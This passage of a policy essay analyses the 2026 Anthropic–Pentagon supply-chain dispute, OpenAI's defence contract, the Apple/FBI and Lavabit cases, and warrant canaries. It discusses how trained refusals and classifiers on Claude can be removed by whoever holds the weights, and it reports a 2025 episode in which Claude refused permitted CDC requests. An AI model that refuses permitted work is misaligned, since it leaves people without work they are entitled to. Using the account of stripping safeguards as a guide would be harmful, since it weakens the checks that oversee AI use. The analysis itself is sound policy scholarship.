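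The main question is how to read "otherwise manipulate". If the phrase takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", it covers only bad actors, and the law does not reach a supplier that states its limits openly. Read on its own, it could cover any supplier that shapes what its product will do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling although Congress's own statements describe a different sort of threat. That is a strong argument about the law's purpose, but the majority has the stronger argument about the contrast between the two statutes, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had previously written "an adversary".

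On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with precedent and with Lin's ruling. The former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have urged the court to grant the petition. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

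Until the court acts, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other federal agencies and with companies that hold defence contracts, while the section 4713 exclusion keeps the company out of the Pentagon's supply chain. A government lawyer's statements in San Francisco slightly narrowed the designation's practical effect on contractors. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published by the law firm Wiley, records the Justice Department's position that a section 3252 designation does not stop a contractor from using Claude on work unrelated to the Pentagon, or from writing software with it under a general licence.

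### The argument about a veto

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about who should answer for military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations, and held that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but not a chief executive whose terms of service kept one out of use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute who also filed a brief supporting the government accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful uses.

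The government also objects to the limits on practical grounds. Michael testified that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of them. A commander would not want to depend on such a call. At the appeal hearing, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military that builds its systems around a model has reason to worry that the supplier will add terms later.

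Officials also say they don't want to do what Anthropic forbids. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two clauses would have restricted the Pentagon very little, and the dispute was mostly about who sets the rules. It's fair to ask why officials would put so much effort into removing limits on things they don't plan to do, though a customer might object to such limits on principle, whatever their immediate effects.

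Anthropic replied that it knew things about the product that its customer did not. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits were based on how the models behave, including how they fail, and were not meant to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. The company thought Claude was too unreliable to make lethal decisions without a human. On surveillance, it argued that AI changes what is possible in ways existing law was not written to address, so requiring only that a use be lawful is too weak a test. Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

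Anthropic's offer to help the Pentagon leave answers most of the objection that its limits gave it a veto, because Anthropic could refuse to take part but could not stop the Pentagon from acting. The Pentagon had also agreed to the limits and could have let the agreement end. It has a stronger case against limits that could interfere with an operation already under way, but the facts favoured Anthropic on that point because it had no access to a model once the Pentagon had it.

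Claude may become reliable enough for weapons that Anthropic would not trust it with in 2026. The company would then have to loosen its limit on those weapons or justify it on grounds other than reliability. Better models, however, make the surveillance concern worse.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems on 27 February, within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In a statement the next day, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, it said the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

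OpenAI's published contract language lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", the term that Anthropic refused. Most of the limits that follow refer to rules that already bind the Pentagon. For example, the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That policy, Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force and a senior review of many autonomous weapons before the military fields them, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. So if the department's procedure approves one, OpenAI's clause permits the use, whereas Anthropic's would have forbidden it.

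The department can also rewrite its directive. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so loosening them later would not change what the Pentagon may do with its models. That would be a protection if a court agreed. The published text is less clear than OpenAI's explanation, because it gives the directive's date in a sentence about testing, while the sentence on human control refers only to what policy "requires".

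The surveillance terms were the weaker part of the first version of OpenAI's contract. They required the Pentagon to obey the Fourth Amendment and the main intelligence statutes when handling private information. But US agencies can lawfully buy a great deal of data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine those records into a detailed picture of one person. After days of criticism, OpenAI announced added wording on 2 March that barred the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons, including tracking them through commercially bought data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract change to use its services. This was a considerable improvement, though the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that an agency describes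 as incidental.

Critics doubted that these arrangements bound the Pentagon. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called them "safety theater"; he later apologised for the memo's tone. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, concluded that the published excerpt did not give OpenAI a free-standing right like Anthropic's to forbid lawful uses. That seems right about the first version, but the March wording goes further than the law in at least one respect, by restricting the use of data that agencies may lawfully buy.

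OpenAI put more weight on how the Pentagon would access the model. The model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safety systems around it and can update the classifiers, and cleared OpenAI staff take part in the work. Because the model is not installed on devices in the field, it could not run on a drone that has lost its connection, though it could still help choose targets for one from the cloud. OpenAI may be able to notice a breach under this arrangement, which Anthropic could not do.

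OpenAI's control of the cloud service could also become a liability. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic might switch off Claude during an operation, because Anthropic had no means of doing so. OpenAI's control comes much closer to that power. If its classifiers blocked a use that the Pentagon considered lawful and urgent, the D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning would fit OpenAI better than it fit Anthropic. OpenAI could also end the contract over a breach, but it would know what happened to Anthropic when it held out.

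### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept its promise, and in the narrow sense the government did not override it. The Pentagon never got a version of the contract without the two limits, and no official used the Defense Production Act to impose one.

The Pentagon had little need to override Anthropic's refusal, because it could replace Claude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrestricted use of Claude was worth 80 to the Pentagon on the scale used earlier for V, and that the best rival model on "all lawful purposes" terms was worth 70. Anthropic's refusal then withheld only 10. Almost any override cost exceeds that, so the Pentagon had good reason to buy from OpenAI instead of compelling Anthropic. Whether the Pentagon uses AI for mass surveillance now depends on the law and on other companies' terms.

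Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably to warn other AI companies and defence contractors. Having OpenAI as a replacement does not explain the punishment, because if OpenAI was good enough, the Pentagon could have let Anthropic leave quietly, as Amodei had offered. Such a penalty can help the state even if its target never gives in, because later suppliers may accept the state's terms without an argument.

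More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The company estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. Lin's order in March prevented much of this, and the government later pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew between April and June. The early injunction helped the company more than a final ruling alone would have, and a smaller developer might not have survived the wait for one.

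The dispute also hurt the government, which went through months of litigation and a court defeat in San Francisco that exposed its private emails. It soon wanted Anthropic's help again. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. Senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it, and the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use it, according to news reports cited by Lin. A developer with a capability that rivals lack can refuse some terms and still remain a supplier. That leverage is an awkward foundation for a safety commitment because it lasts only as long as the developer's lead, and the models with the largest lead are also the ones officials will want most.

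Anthropic's refusal also did not remove Claude from the Pentagon immediately. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months. During that time the two limits still applied on paper, but Anthropic still had no way to check whether the Pentagon followed them. A contract limit on a model the customer already has works only if the customer chooses to comply.

Anthropic's refusal may also have affected OpenAI's contract. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance wording within days, while the dispute was drawing wide attention to that question. Nobody outside the negotiations can show that the refusal caused the change, but a procurement clause probably would not have received so much attention without it. If the dispute did lead to the change, the public argument did more to limit surveillance than the clause Anthropic was defending.

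### Refusing together

The Pentagon could exclude one leading developer and replace it within a day. Capable suppliers could prevent this by all refusing the same thing, because the Pentagon could not exclude all of them without giving up the best American models. A joint refusal would therefore be much harder to override than one company's refusal.

US antitrust law is an obstacle to AI companies jointly insisting on limits to military use. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and a joint refusal to sell except on agreed terms is a classic example. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a government customer in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended poor clients at public expense, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within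 two weeks, but the Court held that the boycott was illegal.

AI developers would say that they wanted safer terms, not more money. They could cite *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants as political expression. But the people in that boycott were customers and campaigners seeking equal treatment, whereas AI developers compete with one another for the contracts in question. A safety motive may not protect them either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to let them argue that competition itself was unsafe.

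Developers can lawfully get part of the effect of an agreement among themselves. Each can decide alone to adopt and publish a limit, and rivals can then decide alone to do the same. Competitors can also lobby Congress together for a statutory limit, because antitrust law does not cover joint petitions to the government. The Defense Production Act provides an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements among companies, but only those the government sponsors, so it would not help firms that want to resist the government.

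Even a lawful united front among developers would be fragile, because the Pentagon needs only one good supplier. If five developers could each supply an adequate model, and each independently had an 80% chance of holding firm under pressure, the chance that all five would hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Pressure on one would probably make the others more likely to yield, and each would know that the contract goes to whoever gives way first. The Pentagon could also use models with public weights without any supplier's consent, and officials might accept a somewhat weaker model if every stronger one came with conditions. If no adequate substitute remained, V would rise for every developer at once, and an order under the Defense Production Act would then become attractive.

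Employees can act where companies cannot. In late February, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their employers to keep the limits that Anthropic was defending. Thirty-eight people working in AI told the court in San Francisco that punishing Anthropic would chill professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned in March over the company's agreement, but the deal went ahead.

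Employee pressure had more effect at Google in 2018, when thousands of staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other contractors continued the work, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025, almost seven years later.

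Staff are free to resign, and penalties against the company do not fall directly on them. US labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it is doubtful whether this covers refusing to work for a particular customer, so those who stay and refuse may lose their jobs. Staff have much less leverage over a change of contract terms than over a demand to retrain a model, because management can sign new terms without them.

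## Built-in limits at Apple and Lavabit, and refusals trained into models

Anthropic could neither check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the two contract limits nor enforce them. Some technology companies have tried a firmer limit against the police by building products that even the companies cannot open. Threatening someone who is unable to comply is pointless, as with the driver who has no control over the truck's locks. Apple and the email company Lavabit both tested this idea in the US, and in each case officials demanded that the company undo its own limit.

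### Apple and the FBI

Until 2014 Apple could extract much of the data on a locked iPhone, and it did so when police brought a warrant. With iOS 8, released that September, Apple began encrypting most of the phone's data with a key that depends on the user's passcode, which Apple does not know. It then told customers it could no longer answer warrants for data on those phones.

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work. Apple handed over the online backups it had, but the latest was from about six weeks before the attack. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it imposed increasingly long delays between guesses.

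On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a special version of its operating system for that one phone. The software would turn off the automatic erasure, remove the delays and let the FBI enter passcode guesses by cable. Each guess takes the phone about 80 milliseconds, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes. The FBI could not use its own software because iPhones accept only system software with Apple's digital signature. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

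Apple could not read the phone, but it could make a tool that would let the FBI get into it. The Justice Department accused the company of having "deliberately raised technological barriers" to a lawful warrant, and argued that only Apple could remove them. Some Apple engineers told the *New York Times* that they might resign rather than write the code.

The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. The Supreme Court had used it in *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977) to make a phone company help police record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order burdened it, and whether the police needed its help. Apple replied that writing software to defeat its own security went far beyond the help ordered in that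 case, and that more such requests would follow.

Meanwhile, in a New York drug case, prosecutors sought an order under the same statute to make Apple open an iPhone that ran iOS 7, an older system. Apple could do this without writing new software, and had done it for investigators about 70 times before. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused to issue the order on 29 February 2016. Congress had debated requiring companies like Apple to help but had not done so, and Orenstein wrote, in a line Rozenshtein quotes, that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". He also thought the burden on Apple included both the hours of work and having to work against the security it had promised its customers. This was Apple's only contested ruling in a case where it could comply and chose not to.

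The court in the California case never ruled on Apple's objections. The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data and dropped the case. James Comey, then the FBI's director, implied that the method had cost more than $1 million, and a senator later put the price at $900,000. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that FBI staff had not thoroughly asked their own colleagues for help before going to court, when one of the bureau's contractors was already about 90% of the way to a solution.

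Apple's built-in limit delayed the FBI by six weeks, led it to spend roughly a million dollars and drew it into a public argument, all over one phone. That didn't stop an investigation of a mass killing, but it would be far too much for an ordinary burglary. Apple could also close the hole in later models, and the FBI would then have to pay again. Much as Lohmann's account of institutions predicts, the limit stopped routine demands but only delayed the one officials cared about most. It also meant the FBI needed an order making Apple write software, which was much more open to legal challenge than a request to copy some files.

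### Lavabit and its encryption key

Lavabit was an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users, which its founder, Ladar Levison, ran with very few staff. In June 2013 a federal court ordered Lavabit to let the FBI record whom one customer was writing to, but not the contents of the messages. Court papers later showed that the customer was Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who had just leaked secret surveillance programmes. Lavabit encrypted the traffic between its users and its servers, so a recording device would have captured nothing readable. Levison told agents that he could get round the encryption but did not want to defeat his own system.

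Prosecutors then obtained a warrant for Lavabit's private encryption key. The same key protected every customer, so anyone who had it could read all of their traffic. The government promised to filter out everyone except its target. Levison offered to write a program to collect that customer's data for $3,500, but the government refused because it wanted the data in real time and did not want to rely on him to gather it.

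On 1 August a judge ordered Levison to hand over the key. He delivered it on paper, as 11 pages of tiny type, and prosecutors complained that an agent would have to type in 2,560 characters without a mistake. The judge then fined Lavabit $5,000 a day until it supplied an electronic copy. Levison gave up the key after two days and closed the company the next day. A gag order prevented him from telling customers why.

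An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014, mainly because Levison had not made his best arguments in the lower court. It therefore never decided whether the government may demand a company's master key. The judges noted that his resistance had deprived the FBI of six weeks of data about its target. Lavabit closed a day after the FBI received the key, so the FBI had little new traffic to read. Levison kept his promise to customers better than most companies could have, but he lost a business he had spent almost ten years building.

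Judges can set fines to suit the company, so a leading AI developer could face far more than $5,000 a day, which would be trivial to it. When Yahoo resisted secret surveillance orders in 2008, the government asked for a fine of $250,000 a day, doubling every week, and Yahoo complied. At that rate, it would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and about $446 million after eight.

In a footnote to a March 2016 brief, the Justice Department suggested that if Apple did not want to write the software, it could hand over its source code and signing key so that the FBI could do the work. The department cited the Lavabit ruling as precedent. Officials can ask for any secret that a safeguard against the state depends on.

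### Three layers of safeguards on Claude

In its August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three ways Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude. The military version, Claude Gov, had weaker forms of these protections.

| Safeguard | How it works | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Training makes the model decline some requests wherever it runs | Present, but Anthropic trained these models to refuse less when handling classified material |
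| Classifiers | Separate programs scan requests and answers, and can block them | A monitor scored requests for risk but could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores |
| Contract terms | The customer promises not to use the model for listed purposes | Present, with fewer prohibitions than commercial customers accept |

Trained refusals were therefore the only safeguard that could work during a military operation. They are appealing as a precommitment device because they remain in the model even on networks that the developer cannot see. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has disabled Claude from performing certain tasks, such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains the model on broader principles that it calls a constitution, which covers values such as privacy and political freedom.

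Training suits some limits much better than others. A request for help with a nerve agent is recognisable from its wording, so training can make a model refuse it. The two limits that the Pentagon wanted to remove concern how the customer uses an answer. A model that identifies a vehicle in a photograph cannot determine whether an officer will check its answer before a weapon fires. A model that summarises one person's records has no information about whether the customer is doing the same to millions of others. Neither court found that training enforced the two limits.

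Trained limits can also stop work that the developer would have allowed. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency and its technology partners to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. The episode was harmless, but government lawyers repeatedly cited it as evidence that Claude might fail when officials need it.

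### Why "we cannot" usually means "we have not"

Anyone who holds a model's weights, including its developer, can remove the safeguards added in training. So when a developer says its model cannot do something, that usually means the developer has not allowed it. Apple was in the same position when it told the court that no software for breaking into the phone existed, because it could have written that software.

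Apple's limit was stronger than trained refusals in one way. The FBI could have held the phone for years and still needed either Apple's signature or a flaw in its software. Once a customer has a model's weights, no secret kept by the developer protects the refusals. An order for the weights would therefore resemble the demand for Lavabit's key, which exposed every customer although prosecutors wanted to follow only one. An agency that wanted an exemption for one purpose would also get a model it could alter for any purpose.

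A developer can come closer to making a model incapable of a dangerous task by leaving the relevant material out of its training data. An agency would then have to supply the knowledge and train the model further. This is a real obstacle for a terrorist group but a smaller one for a government that employs weapons scientists. Leaving material out also works only for skills that the product can do without. A useful general model has to be able to analyse images and combine records, which are the skills that surveillance and targeting need.

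Trained refusals still delay officials, as Apple's encryption did, because officials must ask for engineering work to remove them, which takes longer than getting a signature to change a contract clause.

### Trained restrictions as a supply risk

A drawback of trained refusals became clear only in September 2026, when the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority's first piece of evidence was that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate the model's design in ways that would make Claude fail at national security work the department considered necessary and allowed by contract.

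According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the definition depends on what the company does, "not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a refusal that a developer trains into its model for good reasons and announces publicly can still make the developer a supply-chain risk.

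Anthropic's main factual defence in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) was that it has "no back door or remote kill switch". A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot send it an update as a phone maker can. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train and deliver a new one. Anthropic engineers with security clearance can work on a deployed model only if the Pentagon gives them access and supervises them. Anthropic also offered contract language giving up any veto over operations.

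The majority considered future models as well as the deployed one. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Axios reported that Katsas had raised the point at the May hearing, saying that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". A military that wants to keep up must accept new models from its supplier, and each one gives the supplier another chance to add restrictions.

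Anthropic had a reasonable answer to that too, pointing out that the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test every new model before anyone uses it in operations, and that Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests. If a new version refused too much, the Pentagon could reject it and keep the old one for a while. Judge Lin in San Francisco noted that the government had not explained in its record why such testing would miss a hidden bias.

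Testers find only the refusals they think to look for, so they could miss a restriction that appears only in an unusual situation. In San Francisco, according to Lawfare, the government said it was worried about undisclosed guardrails enforcing the company's private morality. But every developer trains its next model, and the government conceded in that case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Katsas was right that a supplier has influence over future versions, but that is a reason for caution with all AI suppliers and does little to explain why the Pentagon excluded only this one.

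Judge Henderson wrote in her dissent that, under the majority's reading, the company that would replace Anthropic must agree to the defence secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

Developers now have a reason to remove refusals from government versions before anyone asks, because a refusal during an operation could count against them. They should at least publish what their models will decline to do. Publication would meet Schelling's condition that the other side must see a commitment, and a hidden restriction would be much closer to the sabotage that Congress had in mind. Publication would not have saved Anthropic in Washington, but it helped the company in San Francisco.

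With its "no kill switch" argument, Anthropic reassured the Pentagon by showing that it could not interfere, but this also showed that it could not enforce its own limits. Its inability to interfere was real, but it did nothing to protect Anthropic's safety commitments from the Pentagon.

### Deleting the weights or closing the company

A developer under an order it cannot accept might copy Levison and shut down, or it might delete the model. Either would make compliance impossible, at least for a while. The legal risk is much lower for a company that does this before an order arrives. Hours after Lavabit closed, Silent Circle, another encrypted communications company, shut its email service and destroyed the stored messages. No government had asked for them, and the company faced no charges. Levison acted after a court order, and according to NBC News a prosecutor warned his lawyer that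 closing the service might have violated it, though the government did not prosecute him.

An AI developer that waited for a government demand before deleting a model would take a much greater risk. Under federal law, destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation or other official business carries up to 20 years in prison. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to apply that law to a fisherman who had undersized fish thrown overboard, because fish do not store information. A file of model weights does store information, so that reasoning would not exclude it. Deleting a model after an order under the Defense Production Act could also count as wilful disobedience, and officials who expected the deletion could ask a judge for an emergency order to preserve the weights.

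Owners and creditors could object as well. In Delaware, where Anthropic and many other US companies are incorporated, dissolving a company normally requires a vote of the board and then of the shareholders. Because Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, its directors have more room than most boards to weigh the public good against shareholders' profits, but they probably cannot legally destroy the company's most valuable asset over the owners' objections. Lenders often forbid borrowers to dispose of important assets, and if the company were already in bankruptcy, the court would control the weights.

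Some of these problems would remain if a developer set the weights to be deleted automatically whenever a government demanded them. Such a threat deters officials only if they know about it, and officials who know about it can go to court or seize a copy before they make the demand. The trigger might also go off by mistake, for example if somebody misread a letter, and a company would be reluctant to build a system that could erase billions of dollars' worth of work that way. By contrast, Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists.

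Deletion may also deny the state very little. Copies already running on military networks would keep working. If a rival's model is nearly as good, the government loses only the difference between the two, while the developer loses its whole model. Officials would therefore have good reason to doubt that any board would carry out the threat. The threat would be most effective for a model that no rival could match, but officials would also try hardest to secure that model before anyone could delete it.

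Deletion is more feasible for a single model that a developer has decided never to release, if the developer deletes it before anyone outside asks for it. That would cost far less than closing the company and would violate no order. Safety researchers could no longer study the model, and the developer would still know how to make another. But an agency that wanted the model would have to order the developer to retrain it from scratch, which could take months and a great deal of computing power.

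## Warrant canaries from Apple to Riseup

When Ladar Levison closed Lavabit in 2013, a gag order stopped him from telling customers why, so the closure was the only hint he could give them. A warrant canary lets a company give a similar hint and stay in business. The company regularly publishes a statement that it has received no secret demand, and stops publishing it when one arrives. The name comes from the canaries miners took underground to detect carbon monoxide. Some of the earliest warrant canaries were signs in American libraries, according to Just Security's *Twitter’s First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question*. Librarians wrote that the FBI had not been there, and asked readers to watch for the sign's removal.

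A canary works only if the company can legally stop publishing it and readers can work out what its absence means. Companies need canaries only for secret orders, because they can announce an order that carries no gag. Anthropic did so in June 2026 when the government made it cut off foreign users, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama.

### Gag orders and reporting bands

*Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, describes two main kinds of secret demand. One is the national security letter, which the FBI issues without a judge. The FBI can use it to get records such as whom a customer contacted and when, but not the contents of messages. A senior FBI official can add a gag by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations.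 The company cannot tell anyone that the FBI asked, though it can have a court review the gag. The FBI sent more than 15,000 of these letters about Americans and US residents in 2012, according to the *Yale Law Journal* essay *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* (2014).

Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) can also cover the contents of messages. A special court that meets in secret normally approves surveillance inside the US, while the attorney general or the director of national intelligence can authorise surveillance of foreigners abroad. Companies that receive these orders must keep them secret.

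Until 2014 even the number of demands a company had received was classified. After Edward Snowden's leaks the government let companies publish their totals in broad ranges, and in 2015 Congress wrote the ranges into law. A company that has received such demands can choose among four formats:

| Frequency | What the company counts | Width of each band |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | Letters and FISA orders separately, with some further detail | 1,000 |
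| Twice a year | Letters, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders separately | 500 |
| Twice a year | All national security demands together | 250 |
| Once a year | All national security demands together | 100 |

Every series of bands starts at zero, so a company that reports in bands of 500 gives the figure "0–499" whether it has received no letters or 499. The bands therefore hide the change from none to one, which a canary is supposed to reveal.

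A published band proves little about whether a company has received a demand if cautious companies also use bands when they have received none. GitHub, which hosts software code, wrote in its 2015 transparency report that it was not even allowed to say it had received zero. Some readers think any band implies at least one demand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argues this in *What is a warrant canary?* because a company with no demands has no duty to follow the government's formula.

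### Forbidding the truth and compelling a lie

The legal case for canaries rests on the First Amendment. US courts let the government forbid some true statements, as a gag order does, but they are much more reluctant to let it force people to say things. The Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not make drivers display the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on their licence plates. To keep a canary in place after a secret order, the government would have to make a company publish something false, and EFF knew of no case in which a court had upheld that.

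Judge Robert Sack of the federal appeals court in New York suggested in 2011 that the Constitution may limit forced speech more strictly than forced silence. He said Galileo's trial would probably be less notorious if the Church had only forbidden him to say that the earth moves, instead of making him declare that it does not.

The main objection is that silence can disclose a fact if its meaning was agreed beforehand. A company that announces what a missing sentence will mean, and then removes the sentence, has told its readers about the order. Moxie Marlinspike, co-creator of the messaging app Signal, wrote that every lawyer he had consulted thought removing a canary would probably have the same legal consequences as announcing the order (Meyer, 2016, *How Reddit Strongly Hinted It Received a Secret Surveillance Order*). The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just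 Died* (2016), called canaries a "high-school trick" that would not fool judges, though he admitted that they seemed to be working.

This objection is a better argument for punishing a company after it drops a canary than for forcing it to keep lying. A judge could refuse to compel the false statement and still find that the company broke its gag. The Intercept (2015) found no public record of a court test. EFF advised companies that receive a gagged order to ask a court for permission before dropping the canary. It also suggested publishing each statement a few months after the period it covers, so that a judge would have time to rule.

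### Apple's missing sentence

Apple published its first transparency report in November 2013. It ended with the statement that "Apple has never received an order under Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act" and that the company would expect to challenge one. Section 215 let the government demand business records, and intelligence agencies had used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Apple disclosed the canary to the government by attaching the report to its brief in the surveillance court. EFF wrote that if the sentence disappeared, users could safely assume that Apple had received such an order.

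In September 2014 a reporter noticed that the sentence was missing from Apple's later reports. But the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian pointed out that the reports had a similar line stating that Apple had received no orders for bulk data. He concluded that a canary "needs to stay in the same place and use the same language" (quoted in Techdirt, *Did Apple Keep Or Remove Its Warrant Canary Concerning PATRIOT Act Requests?*, 2014). The *Yale Law Journal* essay attributed the disappearance to a change in the format of Apple's reports and called it probably a false alarm.

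The replacement line rules out less than the original did. A Section 215 order for one customer's records would have made the 2013 sentence false but not the new one. Apple still published the bulk-data line in its report for the second half of 2025, next to figures for FISA content requests. It received between 500 and 999 of those requests, covering between 77,500 and 77,999 accounts, or roughly 80 to 160 accounts per request. Apple does not explain how many accounts would make an order "bulk". Users can learn little from the line while it remains, though they would learn something if Apple removed it.

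### Reddit's missing paragraph

Reddit stated in January 2015 that it had never received a national security letter, a FISA order or any other classified request for user information. Its next annual report, in March 2016, omitted that statement. When users asked why, the chief executive, Steve Huffman, replied that he had been "advised not to say anything one way or the other" and added that "even with the canaries, we're treading a fine line".

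Readers reasonably inferred that Reddit had received some national security request, but they could not tell which kind, partly because the government restricts when companies may report zero requests. Just Security's *Bye-Bye Birdie* explains that the government allows a company that has never received any national security request to say so. Once the company has received a single national security letter, it may not say that it has received no FISA orders. Reddit therefore had to drop the whole paragraph whichever kind of request it received.

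Schneier pointed out that the request might have concerned one user or millions, and that nobody outside knew whether Reddit was fighting it. He could not think of anything useful to do with the news. Just Security agreed that users had little reason to leave the site, but said the episode had at least made people ask about these requests. As a penalty for an override, the missing paragraph brought the government some press coverage of its secrecy rules but nothing that would have made it reconsider the request.

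### Riseup's lapse and its explanation

Riseup, a collective that provides email to political activists, used a broad canary to state, among other things, that it had never received a secret government subpoena or disclosed any user's communications to a third party. It promised to update the statement about once a quarter. It did so on 16 August 2016, but by late November the next update was nearly two weeks overdue, The Intercept (2016) reported, and some users had concluded that something was wrong.

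In February 2017, once it was free to speak, Riseup (2017) confirmed that it had received two sealed FBI warrants and complied with them. One concerned the contact address of a gang that extorted money by threatening to knock websites offline, and the other an account used for ransomware. Riseup had run out of legal options, and refusing would have meant contempt of court, with possible jail for its members or the end of the organisation. It could not renew its canary because any new version would have broken the gag order.

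The canary worked, but it misled people about how serious the matter was. Riseup had no sympathy for extortionists and had given the FBI no general access to its systems, yet activists feared that the whole service was compromised. The collective concluded that its canary had been frightening users over minor events, and narrowed it. The *Canary Statement* now denies only that anyone has compromised Riseup's infrastructure, obtained its private encryption keys or forced it to change its system to let outsiders in. It does not mention gag orders, FISA orders or national security letters, so a warrant for one mailbox would no longer make it lapse.

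Riseup signs the new statement every three months with a cryptographic key, so readers can check that nobody has altered it. Each version links to a recent news article to show that Riseup did not sign it in advance. The latest signature is dated 2 November 2026, one day late. Riseup also began to encrypt users' stored mail so that only they could open it, which would make it harder for Riseup to comply with another such warrant.

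### How much a missing canary proves

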